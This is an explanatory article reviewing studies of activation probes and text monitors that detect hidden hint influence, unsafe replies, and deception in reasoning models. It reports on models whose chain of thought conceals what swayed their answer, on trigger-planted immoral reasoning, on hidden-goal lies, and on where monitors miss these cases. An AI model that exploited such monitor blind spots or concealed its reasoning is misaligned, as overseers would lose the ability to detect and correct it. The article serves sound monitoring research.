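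The original models didn't rely on the hints consistently enough to study. CODI's accuracy on arithmetic even fell, from 55.5% to 30.7%, when it was given the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained all four versions further, until the models gave the correct answer more than 90% of the time when hinted. During this training, they saved copies that relied on the hints to different degrees.

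The table compares two trained monitors. One is a language model fine-tuned on the question, the answer and any written reasoning. The other is an attention probe on the activations at the answer tokens. The AUROCs are averages over the saved copies, calculated from the published scores.

| How the model reasons | Arithmetic, text monitor | Arithmetic, probe | Commonsense, text monitor | Commonsense, probe |
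|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| In words | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| In continuous states (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| In continuous states (SIM-CoT) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The probe was the most consistent monitor, scoring 0.90 or 0.91 on arithmetic however the model reasoned. This is probably because every version has to produce an answer, and whatever makes it produce the hinted one must be in the activations at that point. Consistent with this, the probes gave most weight to the predicted answer itself. On commonsense questions, the probe led by a wide margin for three of the four versions, even though the text monitor had also learned from labelled examples. This is better evidence than the comparison with GPT-5-nano that activations can contain information a trained text monitor fails to find in the text.

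The first row is a reason for some caution about the high arithmetic scores. The model in that row wrote no reasoning, yet a text monitor that saw only the question and a bare answer scored 0.87. The monitor had probably learned which problems the model tends to get wrong without help. A probe may benefit from the same information, so its score of 0.91 should be compared with 0.87 rather than 0.5.

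### Contradictions in the written reasoning

On arithmetic, the text monitor matched the probe when the model wrote out its reasoning, even when the text didn't mention the hint. In one response, the model calculated 20 − 4 = 16, then 16 ÷ 20 × 100 = 80, but answered 60, the number in the hint. Ferreira and colleagues found that the answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of responses where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4% of other responses. A rule that flagged only these contradictions would have an AUROC of about 0.88. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given only instructions, including advice to look for such contradictions, also scored 0.88.

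Commonsense reasoning rarely breaks down so visibly. In one example the model reasoned that a comforter belongs in a bedroom and then chose "living room", but it could usually find a plausible argument for whatever the user had suggested. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26% of the influenced responses and 7% of the others, so flagging responses on that basis alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.60. To confirm that the text monitor depended on contradictions, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the influenced commonsense responses with reasoning from unrelated questions. The monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

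A better text monitor may also catch some of Young's silent cases, the 11.8%, because a careful reader can see when an answer doesn't follow from the argument before it, which a keyword search can't detect. Probes are more useful where the reasoning is loose enough to support several answers.

Turning the continuous states back into words helped only with arithmetic. A standard technique lists the tokens closest to each state, and a text monitor trained on those lists reached about 0.89 for both CODI and SIM-CoT. The lists often contained numbers from the calculation, but on commonsense questions they were mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's own decoder did no better on those questions, producing lines about people going "to a vacation in a house" in response to questions about fish markets and gold reserves.

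The commonsense probes also generalized poorly. When Ferreira and colleagues tested them on a second set of questions, about social situations, the SIM-CoT probe's score fell to 0.53, close to guessing, and the CODI probe's fell to 0.74. The arithmetic probes lost little on new problems. All of these results come from one very small base model that the researchers had trained to rely on hints, so they provide little evidence about how often larger models rely on hints or how easily a probe would detect it.

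In a second study of continuous states, *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on short moral dilemmas so that one trigger in the prompt led to immoral reasoning with a decent answer, and a second trigger led to an immoral answer. Ramjee trained probes on runs whose answers differed and tested them on runs whose answers were nearly all decent. The AUROC was 0.951 at the first of six states and 0.651 at the last. In both training and test data, the first trigger appeared in every positive example and no negative one. The probes may therefore have detected the trigger itself, which is again the problem of presence and reliance.

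The 2026 workshop paper *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* gives similar evidence for models that reason in words. It reports that simple probes kept high recall on misbehaving models whose written reasoning had come to look harmless.

### Larger models and harder questions

The largest model in the two main experiments had eight billion weights. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, including a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. They chose MMLU questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added an answer key that gave a different answer. They sampled each question with its key up to sixteen times to collect one response that followed the key and one that didn't. They kept only questions where the responses didn't mention the key, and in the main test they removed the reasoning before reading the activations.

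The researchers trained their probes on a large collection of false statements rather than on this task. After each response, they appended a question for the model, such as whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". The best probes were close to perfect on Qwen models with nine billion or more parameters.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the pairs set motivated responses against resistant ones, and anyone with the answer key could separate those by checking whether the answer matched it. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the model's own reply by comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This worked about as well as the probe on the larger models, though the probe did better on the smallest. Mehta found that models usually denied a hint's influence when asked, but a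 model can deny it every time and still give "no" a slightly higher probability when it has followed the hint. A monitor with access to those probabilities may not need a probe for this task.

Most of these experiments used questions that a model could answer without much written reasoning, so they don't show whether influence still goes unmentioned when the model needs that reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested this with difficult medical diagnoses. They kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without thinking first, so the chain of thought couldn't be a justification for an answer the model already had. They then compared responses with and without particular facts about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned this influence.

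Their explanation resembles the case of the agent that skips a safety check in one unwritten step. A model might need several written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account within a single pass through the network. They expect an influence to become visible in the text when handling it takes many consecutive steps. The influences here were legitimate medical facts rather than misleading hints, and nobody ran a probe on the responses. But the results show that the problem Young's third tier is meant to solve also occurs on hard questions, where a chain of thought should be most informative.

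## Predicting an answer or an unsafe reply while the model is still thinking

Most of the probes that looked for a hint's influence used activations from just before the thinking or after it. A company can also run a probe at every point during the thinking and act on the score before the model writes its reply. Researchers have tried this to predict which option a model will choose and whether it will refuse a harmful request or comply.

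### How early the answer can be predicted

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways to predict the final choice of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B from the thinking written so far. They used their attention probe; *forced answering*, which cuts off the thinking and makes the model choose immediately; and a text monitor, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read the partial thinking. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and from the harder GPQA Diamond.

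On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were fairly accurate from the start, while the text monitor caught up later. On one history question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

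To measure the difference, they divided the thinking into steps of 5% of its length, smoothed the accuracy curves and compared how steeply they rose:

$$\text{performativity}=\text{average of }\left|\text{slope}_{\text{probe}}-\text{slope}_{\text{monitor}}\right|.$$

Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time throughout, while the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 30% to 90%. Over the whole length of the thinking, the probe's slope is 0 and the monitor's is 0.6, so the result is 0.6. If both climb from 30% to 90%, the result is 0.

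| Model and questions | Probe against text monitor | Forced answering against text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

This measure shows how fast the monitor closes its gap with the probe, not how large the gap is. It would also be 0 if the probe stayed at 90% and the monitor at 50%, even though the text would then reveal less than the activations throughout.

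R1's GPQA value of 0.012 is good evidence that its text and activations change together on hard questions. The evidence for GPT-OSS is weaker, since its GPQA value is still about half its MMLU value. Its probe, trained on MMLU, also averaged 50.7% accuracy on GPQA, compared with 67.8% for R1's. But a poor probe can't fully explain the result, because forced answering doesn't use a probe and gives 0.185.

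Difficulty also depends on the model, since a large model may simply recall an answer that a small one has to work out. Averaged over all of the thinking, probes predicted the MMLU answers of a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on R1's outputs 55.4% of the time. This rose to 73.4% for a 32-billion-weight version and 88.0% for R1 itself.

### What an early answer means

Being able to predict a model's answer early doesn't show that the model is hiding a decision. In their summary of the work, Boppana and colleagues write that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception. Training rewards R1 for correct answers and gives it little reason to state its current best guess. If only accuracy counts, it can also make sense for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident.

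Treating a probe's prediction as final at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer to one question about Python syntax. The probe at first predicted option B, which fits Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% as R1 worked through the choices. At step 38, R1 began to consider how Python 3 differs, and both its text and the probe's prediction moved to C.

The text monitor was also bound to lag because of its instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. These instructions make sense for measuring what the text discloses, but the results greatly understate what a text monitor could predict. If R1 and a monitor that hasn't read R1's thinking each answer 90% of MMLU questions correctly, they must choose the same option at least 80% of the time.

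Even a correct early prediction may not match what the model would answer at that moment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested step-by-step arithmetic and found that the answer a model gave when asked directly changed substantially during the chain of thought, and usually became reliably correct only near the end. The paper recommends comparing a probe with the model's own current answer and checking whether that answer lasts. Boppana and colleagues' forced answers allow the comparison with the current answer. When the probe and the forced answer disagreed early in R1's thinking on MMLU, R1's final answer matched the forced answer more often than the probe's prediction.

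*Drop the Act* (2026) points out that forced answering shows when a correct answer can be extracted, not whether the written reasoning produced it. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a word problem with 1,200, then subtracts a distance it had forgotten and corrects the answer to 200. The paper treats the correction as the point where the model commits to its answer, so it counts only the later restatement as performative, not the change of mind.

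For Young's silent cases, predicting the answer isn't enough. If a probe predicts D for the planet question at the first thinking token, it may have detected either the professor's influence or an ordinary mistake about Neptune.

### Moments of reconsideration

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If these phrases were only a habit, they should be just as common when the probe's confidence stays high throughout as when it doesn't. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark each backtrack, sudden realisation or reconsidered step in the thinking. They then picked out the responses in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish, which were 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses.

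The confident responses had 0.020 such moments per step, or one every 50 steps, while the others had 0.045, or one every 22. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 for the confident responses and 0.096 for the others. So reconsideration is a modest sign of uncertainty. The abstract's claim that these moments appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction is too strong, since the most confident responses still had them at nearly half the rate of the others.

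The timing was much less consistent. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after the probe's confidence shifted by at least 20 points as in other stretches. This didn't hold on GPQA, and the patterns changed with the window length and the minimum shift counted. A text monitor therefore can't use the word "wait" to locate when the model's likely answer changed.

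### Stopping the thinking early

A probe that predicts the answer reliably can also save computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped the thinking as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer:

| Model | MMLU: share of original accuracy kept | MMLU: thinking tokens saved | GPQA Diamond: share of original accuracy kept | GPQA Diamond: thinking tokens saved |
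|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 67.7% | 100.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9% | 61.3% | 98.2% | 26.1% |

The 100.8% is probably luck, since it amounts to about one extra correct answer out of 157 questions. With the threshold lowered to 80%, R1 used half as many tokens on GPQA and kept 97% of its accuracy.

The savings depend on stopping each response at the right place. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared a probe with a rule that cuts every chain of thought at the same fraction of its length. The rule lost more accuracy than the probe on every dataset that the probe hadn't been trained on. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition where the chains of thought were longer.

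Early stopping may make text monitoring harder. Boppana and colleagues measured only accuracy and token counts, so it isn't clear how often the two-thirds of R1's thinking that early stopping removed would have contained something needed for monitoring. In Young's anatomy example, the model argued for the correct option before mentioning the answer key, so early stopping could have removed that mention.

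### Will the reply be safe?

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested a prediction more directly useful for safety. They gave harmful requests to five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other developers had fine-tuned these models to reason, which made them more likely to comply.

The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model write a reply from each cut. An automated judge labelled the replies safe or unsafe. With thinking limited to 500 tokens, one request produced about 33 examples. The probe was a logistic classifier on the activations at the last token of a sentence. The scores below are F1 for finding *safe* replies, which were the minority, on one 7-billion-weight model:

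| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Each benchmark's own harm classifier, applied to the thinking | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Seven graduate students in computer science also tried the task on 60 examples. Those who first studied 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and those who didn't averaged 57. Their accuracies were 76% and 78%, but up to three-quarters of the replies are unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time would do nearly as well. Some students used irrelevant features, such as the length of the thinking. One estimated that studying the training examples properly would take 20 hours. A probe trained on the same 100 examples did better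 than both groups, and better than GPT-4.1 with the examples in its prompt.

Chan and colleagues conclude that activations predict the reply better than the text does. The F1 scores support this for all five models, but the results are less clear on a second measure, which averages precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) over all possible thresholds. On the two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, a Qwen and a Llama, the probe scored 52.7 and 54.2, while a harm classifier that checked the thinking paragraph by paragraph scored 53.2 and 61.1. The classifier may have ranked the responses about as well as the probe did but used the wrong threshold for this task. It was also built to judge whether a text is harmful, not to predict what the model will write next.

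*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) provides some evidence that the thinking text can be more useful than Chan and colleagues' scores suggest. In 1,250 responses from a 4-billion-weight Qwen reasoning model, a text monitor that could read the prompt and the thinking predicted unsafe replies at least as well as probes did. Those probes used activations from a different, larger model that had processed the same text, so the result is weak evidence about probes on the model's own activations.

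### How soon a refusal becomes predictable

The F1 of Chan and colleagues' probe rose steadily from about 50 before the first sentence of thinking to between 75 and 80 at the end. Most of the text monitors scored close to 50 when given all of the thinking. For predictions 50 sentences ahead, probes given only the first few sentences scored 35 to 40, and those given 30 to 40 sentences scored 50 to 60. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half of the thinking.

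Probes trained on complete chains of thought also predicted later replies better than probes trained specifically to look ahead. This suggests that the outcome is often settled well before the thinking ends.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this more directly on four open reasoning models. A probe on the first thinking token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The word at that position was almost no help by itself. They then kept the first 20% of a chain of thought and had the model complete it eight times. They measured disagreement among the eight replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction that refused. This is 0 when all the replies agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it averaged below 0.2. If every opening had the same refusal rate, an average of 0.2 would mean that about 95% of the replies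 agreed.

The text gave a different impression because it sometimes switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. About 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of the sampled replies already had the same outcome, so a text monitor could easily misclassify them as real indecision. Ri and colleagues add that an early prediction isn't a fault in itself, because some requests are so plainly harmful that they need no deliberation.

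### Following the score from token to token

A probe's score at one moment doesn't show how the score changed before then. Suppose the score for harmfulness runs 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 in one response and stays at 0.3 in another. Both end at the same score, but only the first response looked dangerous partway through. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) called the full sequence of scores a *probe trajectory* and tested whether its shape helps to predict the reply.

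They used seven open models with up to 32 billion weights. Scores from single tokens were too erratic to follow, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. They therefore had the probe keep the highest value so far of each internal feature and calculate its score from those. The score can still fall, because some features count against harmfulness. On a standard test set, this method had an average AUROC of 0.925, against 0.913 for averaging over tokens and 0.720 for the last token alone. (They had earlier reported that averaging did little better than guessing, but traced that result to a rounding error.)

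A second classifier then received 55 measurements of each trajectory. Some described volatility, such as how often the score crossed its own average. Others described the trend, such as its slope or how far it had fallen from its peak. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared this classifier with the probe's final score in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data:

| AUROC of the final score alone | Combinations | Average gain from the trajectory | Combinations that improved |
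|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 | 34 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 | 27 |
| 0.80 or higher | 49 | 0.000 | 28 |

The trajectory may not account for all of the large gain in the first row. The original probe was trained on ready-made conversations labelled as harmful or harmless, while the second classifier was also trained on what each model actually did. In one of the weakest cases, the final score had an AUROC of 0.307, which is worse than guessing because it usually ranked harmful replies below safe ones. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC to 0.693 without using the trajectory, compared with 0.802 for the second classifier.

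On the standard test set, which allows a fairer comparison, the final score averaged about 0.92 across the seven models, and the trajectory classifier raised that to 0.96. But a probe trained directly on the models' own behaviour also averaged 0.96 from a single reading, so most of the benefit on this test seems to come from better labels.

Erratic scores were a more useful sign of wrong answers in mathematics than of harmful replies. For harmful replies, the most informative measurements described where the score ended up, which helps explain why a single late reading can predict them so well.

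### Thinking that contradicts the reply

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the model writes in its thinking that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gives harmful instructions in its reply. Such responses resemble Young's silent cases, because a monitor that relies on the thinking will miss them. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found harmless-looking thinking before a harmful reply in 3% to 12% of responses, depending on the model and the dataset.

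They tested their monitors on 508 of these responses, with the alarm set to flag 5% of safe replies. The final score caught 38.4% and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both missed roughly 60% of the cases where a probe is most needed, although their average scores on ordinary test data were excellent.

Some of the 508 may not be real contradictions. An automated classifier labelled both the thinking and the reply. In one printed example, the thinking plans harmless prank calls, and the reply suggests pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. In another, the thinking plans "realistic enough" messages that encourage self-harm, supposedly for research, and the reply contains them. The classifier labelled this thinking safe, but a careful reader would have expected a harmful reply.

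### What an early warning allows

A monitor that waits for the thinking to finish can still block the reply, because the model writes the reply afterwards. An earlier warning also lets a company stop the model to save the remaining computation, or redirect its thinking. If the outcome is usually settled after 20% of a 4,000-token chain of thought, stopping there saves 3,200 tokens. *ForeSight* (2026) describes an even earlier method, which uses the activations after the first generated token to predict whether the finished reply will be harmful.

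When its check is triggered, *REACT* (2026) adds a learned safety direction to the model's activations once, near the start of the thinking, to steer it away from an unsafe reply. The model then continues as normal. The paper reports substantial safety gains with minimal degradation on harmless requests. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a small early change can redirect everything that follows, which is not possible once the text is finished.

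Early predictions rest on weaker evidence, but they can be nearly as good as later ones. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' trajectory classifier had an average AUROC of 0.906 after 5% of the thinking (about 30 tokens in a typical response to these requests) and 0.944 after all of it. Much of the early performance must come from the prompt, which is also part of the classifier's input. A company could use an early score to send a request to a stronger monitor, and wait for a later score before stopping the model.

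A text monitor can also read thinking as the model writes it, so early warning isn't unique to probes. A fair comparison would use a text monitor trained to predict the final reply, with the same partial thinking and labels as the probe.

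## Whether probes still work on unfamiliar cases

Most of the probes described so far were tested on cases much like their training examples. A probe for Young's third tier won't have that advantage, because its developers have to train it on cases that someone could label, then rely on it for responses where neither the answer text nor the thinking tokens contain any sign of what it is meant to detect.

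### Labels for cases that no text reveals

Researchers can label the silent cases in a hint test by rerunning the question without the hint. But in ordinary use, nobody knows which part of a long prompt to remove, and a goal the model picked up in training isn't in the prompt.

One shortcut is to label a response as deceptive only if the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that this labels deceptive responses as harmless when the model doesn't write down its intention. If a model deceives in 100 of 1,000 responses but writes down its intention in only 80 of them, a probe that flags only those 80 would get a perfect score. A probe that flags all 100 would seem to raise 20 false alarms, so developers who compared the two scores would choose the worse probe.

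Staged deception is easier to label but harder to interpret, because a model that plays a deceptive character may just be following instructions, and a prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. It's unclear whether that claim should count as a lie.

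Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple cases work on serious ones. They don't predict that the probes will fail, but a company would want evidence that they work before it halted a deployment because of an alarm.

A company might eventually confirm a handful of real cases to train probes on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples, rather than as few as the positive ones, raised the best probes' average AUROC by 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on a test of honesty. Doubling the number of spam examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. On spam text messages, which the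 training data didn't cover, the extra ordinary examples barely changed AUROC and slightly lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report the most hopeful result. They trained probes mostly on falsehoods that anyone could label from the transcript, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's result. They then tested the probes on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so only that model was lying. With the thinking tokens removed, no text monitor could have told the transcripts apart. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate.

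This is good evidence that a probe can generalize from lies that a reader could detect in the text to lies that a reader couldn't. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same setting. But Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the thinking themselves, so the test doesn't show that a monitor that could read it would have failed. The result also covers only statements that the model has reason to treat as false. If a model copies the professor's answer of D in the planet question, its activations may not mark D as false.

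### How a good probe fails on new data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. On other datasets, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model flagged only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but 5.4% of the requests in a harmless collection. Lowering the alarm threshold is unlikely to fix this, because the probe already flags harmless requests about ten times as often as harmful ones.

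To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in requests but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests. When the researchers reworded the same harmless content, the probes classified 83–100% of it as harmless. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. These mistakes were likely because each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so any difference in style would separate the two.

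A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on these scenarios scored at least 0.869, so the original probe had learned a direction that didn't generalize.

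Yoo and Skapars largely fixed this by restricting the probe to between 8 and 15 selected directions, which raised the two lower scores to about 0.93 and 0.83. However, they selected the directions using labelled examples from the new scenarios, which developers lack for residual cases. When a language model chose the directions using only descriptions of the training examples, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

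Smaller changes can also make probes less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues' commonsense probes did worse on questions about social situations, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs. Training and inputs can shape a model's activations as well as its text, so the pressures that make text unreliable can also affect probes.

### Instructed and hint-induced reasoning

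Angdembay and colleagues tested whether artificial examples of unfaithful reasoning can replace human-labelled ones. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of responses that human annotators had labelled by whether the written reasoning was the real basis of the answer. Developers might want to create more examples because the collection contains only 340 unfaithful responses.

The researchers created two kinds of examples. In the *instructed* kind, a model either solved a mathematics problem itself or received the correct answer and an instruction to justify it. Both responses ended with the same correct answer.

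The *hint-induced* examples came from problems that a model had got wrong. The model was asked each problem again, this time with a note that the user thought the answer was a particular option, which was the correct one. The response was kept if the model switched to that option without mentioning the user. In one case, Llama answered E to an algebra problem without a hint, then wrote a tidy derivation of B after the user suggested B. The comparison group consisted of problems that the model had solved without a hint.

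The researchers removed the instruction or hint from the text, fed the rest back through the model, and recorded the activations at the final token. They reduced the activations to the 50 directions with the most variation and fitted a logistic probe. On held-out instructed examples from seven models, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. On hint-induced examples, it was 0.752 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.835 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

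The probes did much worse on the human-labelled responses. These are average AUROCs over all layers:

| Training examples | Model | Human-labelled, wrong answers | Human-labelled, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Llama | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Instructed | Qwen | not reported | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced | Llama | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Hint-induced | Qwen | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only the score of 0.616 is clearly better than chance, and it is far too low to use for an alarm. The result is also odd, because the hint-induced examples all end in right answers but helped only with wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the training data was hints on logic questions. Qwen's probe transferred weakly to wrong answers, and Llama's didn't transfer. A developer could not have known in advance which training set would suit which model.

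The result is still a useful warning about instructed examples, which are the easiest to produce. A probe can separate them well without learning anything that applies to reasoning that people judged unfaithful.

The hint-induced labels are noisy. When Angdembay and colleagues reran Llama on the same problems without a hint, it solved 59% of them, so many of the switches may have been luck. Keeping only the problems that Llama also failed on two further attempts gave a similar transfer score, 0.596, but left 47 hint-induced examples, too few to rule out that the score was due to chance.

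### Where the model was wrong

Unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect when the answer is wrong, because a monitor has to distinguish mistaken reasoning from reasoning that didn't produce the answer. Wrong answers account for 69% of the unfaithful responses in the collection. None of the automatic text measures that Angdembay and colleagues tried did detectably better than chance on these answers. One measure removes each step of the reasoning in turn and checks how much the model's answer shifts. A prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, did better, but its AUROC fell from 0.830 on right answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

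Probes trained directly on the human labels reached about 0.67 on Llama's wrong answers. On Qwen's wrong answers, the researchers detected no reliable signal, though they had only 126 responses. In both models, probes trained on wrong answers didn't work on right ones, and vice versa.

For Llama's wrong answers, the probe and GPT-4o-mini seem to have used different evidence. Their scores were almost uncorrelated, and averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.599 for GPT-4o-mini alone. A third tier needs this kind of independence, but the result comes from only 144 responses by one small model, and a stronger text monitor might have done as well without the probe.

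### Nine tasks for monitors of the thinking

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 does poorly when it reads a model's thinking from unfamiliar data. Eight use the thinking of Qwen3-32B, and the ninth uses the replies of Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary chat model.

They compared GPT-5.2 with linear and attention probes and with a probe based on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They also trained a classifier on *word counts*, with more weight on words that appear in few texts. The table covers unfamiliar data and uses g-mean² unless it names another measure. Guessing gives a g-mean² of 0.25.

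| What the method had to judge | Probes | Word counts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model stop thinking soon? | AUROC above 0.90 for all three | Far ahead of GPT-5.2 | Worse than guessing |
| Will Gemma use a command to delete itself? | Linear and autoencoder best; attention moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Will this thinking raise or lower the confidence the model reports? | Near zero | Near zero | Near guessing |
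| Did a user's opinion sway the answer? | Fell to guessing | Fell least | Fell to guessing |
| Did a professor's opinion sway the answer? | Attention 0.67; linear and autoencoder fell moderately | 0.40 | 0.46 without examples |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Near guessing; linear fell most | 0.24 | Near guessing |
| Is this thinking unusually long for the question? | Attention level with GPT-5.2; others behind | Behind | Among the best |
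| How undecided is the model at this point? | Attention −0.88 (R²) | Negative (R²) | −1.64 without examples (R²) |
| Which earlier sentences can be cut? | Not tested | Not tested | No method did well |

(An R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The attention probe had scored 0.42 on familiar data.)

In the professor task, which is the closest to Young's silent cases, the hint always pointed to the right answer, as in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment. With wrong hints, a monitor could reach an AUROC above 0.96. On familiar data, GPT-5.2 had the highest AUROC, 0.77, followed by the linear probe (0.66), word counts (0.65), the autoencoder probe (0.63) and the attention probe (0.60). On everyday physical problems, the attention probe moved from last to first.

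That is encouraging for probes, but the test used only 20 unfamiliar questions, and the labels are more reliable for questions than for individual responses. Ivanova and colleagues counted a response as swayed if it matched the hint on a question where hints had a large effect overall. Some of those responses would have been right without the hint, so they adjusted recall, as Guan and colleagues had.

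The task with the user's opinion has a different weakness. The model tended to be less certain in the swayed responses, and a simple measure of uncertainty detected them with an AUROC of 0.83. A probe could therefore score well by detecting uncertainty instead of the opinion's influence.

Several of the failures came from alarm thresholds, which the researchers chose on validation data and which often didn't suit the test data. For self-deletion, the probes and GPT-5.2's numerical scores had similar AUROCs, but the probes had better g-mean² because their thresholds suited the test data better.

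Averaged over the seven yes-or-no tasks, every trained method beat every version of GPT-5.2. The comparison favours the trained methods, partly because they learned from up to 46,160 examples, while GPT-5.2 got a handful or none. It also favours them because Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which language-model monitors fall short. They say that most of these tasks don't resemble realistic deployments, largely because language-model monitors already do well in realistic deployments.

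### When word counts do as well as a probe

GPT-5.2 did worst at predicting when Qwen would stop thinking. It said the end was near in at least 93% of the unfamiliar cases, when the true share was half. Word counts also did far better than GPT-5.2, so the text must have contained evidence that GPT-5.2 didn't use, and the activations weren't the only source.

If a classifier that only counts words is as accurate as a probe, developers have no reason to think that the activations added anything. The probe may have learned the same words, or it may have detected the property in some deeper way that this comparison can't reveal. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers using counts of words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data, close to their probes. Their tests on reworded requests gave direct evidence that the probes depended on surface features.

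*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule by subtracting the best text-based score from the probe's score and treating only the remainder as evidence of information inside the model. Applying the rule to Angdembay and colleagues' hint-induced examples leaves about 0.11 of AUROC for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. For Llama, the best competing score came from a probe given only the question. That probe could do fairly well because the swayed responses came from different, harder problems than the genuine ones.

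The advantage of probes over word counts varies widely. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts scored within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes for a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to predict where a model's reasoning commits to deception, and found that word counts performed close to chance while activations gave a useful signal.

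Methods that perform similarly on familiar data may perform differently on unfamiliar data. In the professor task, word counts did slightly better than the attention probe on familiar questions but much worse when the questions changed. In the user-opinion task, however, word counts held up better than the probes.

### Checks for a probe result

Developers can't test a probe on cases that nobody can label, but they can rule out the likeliest reasons for a misleading score.

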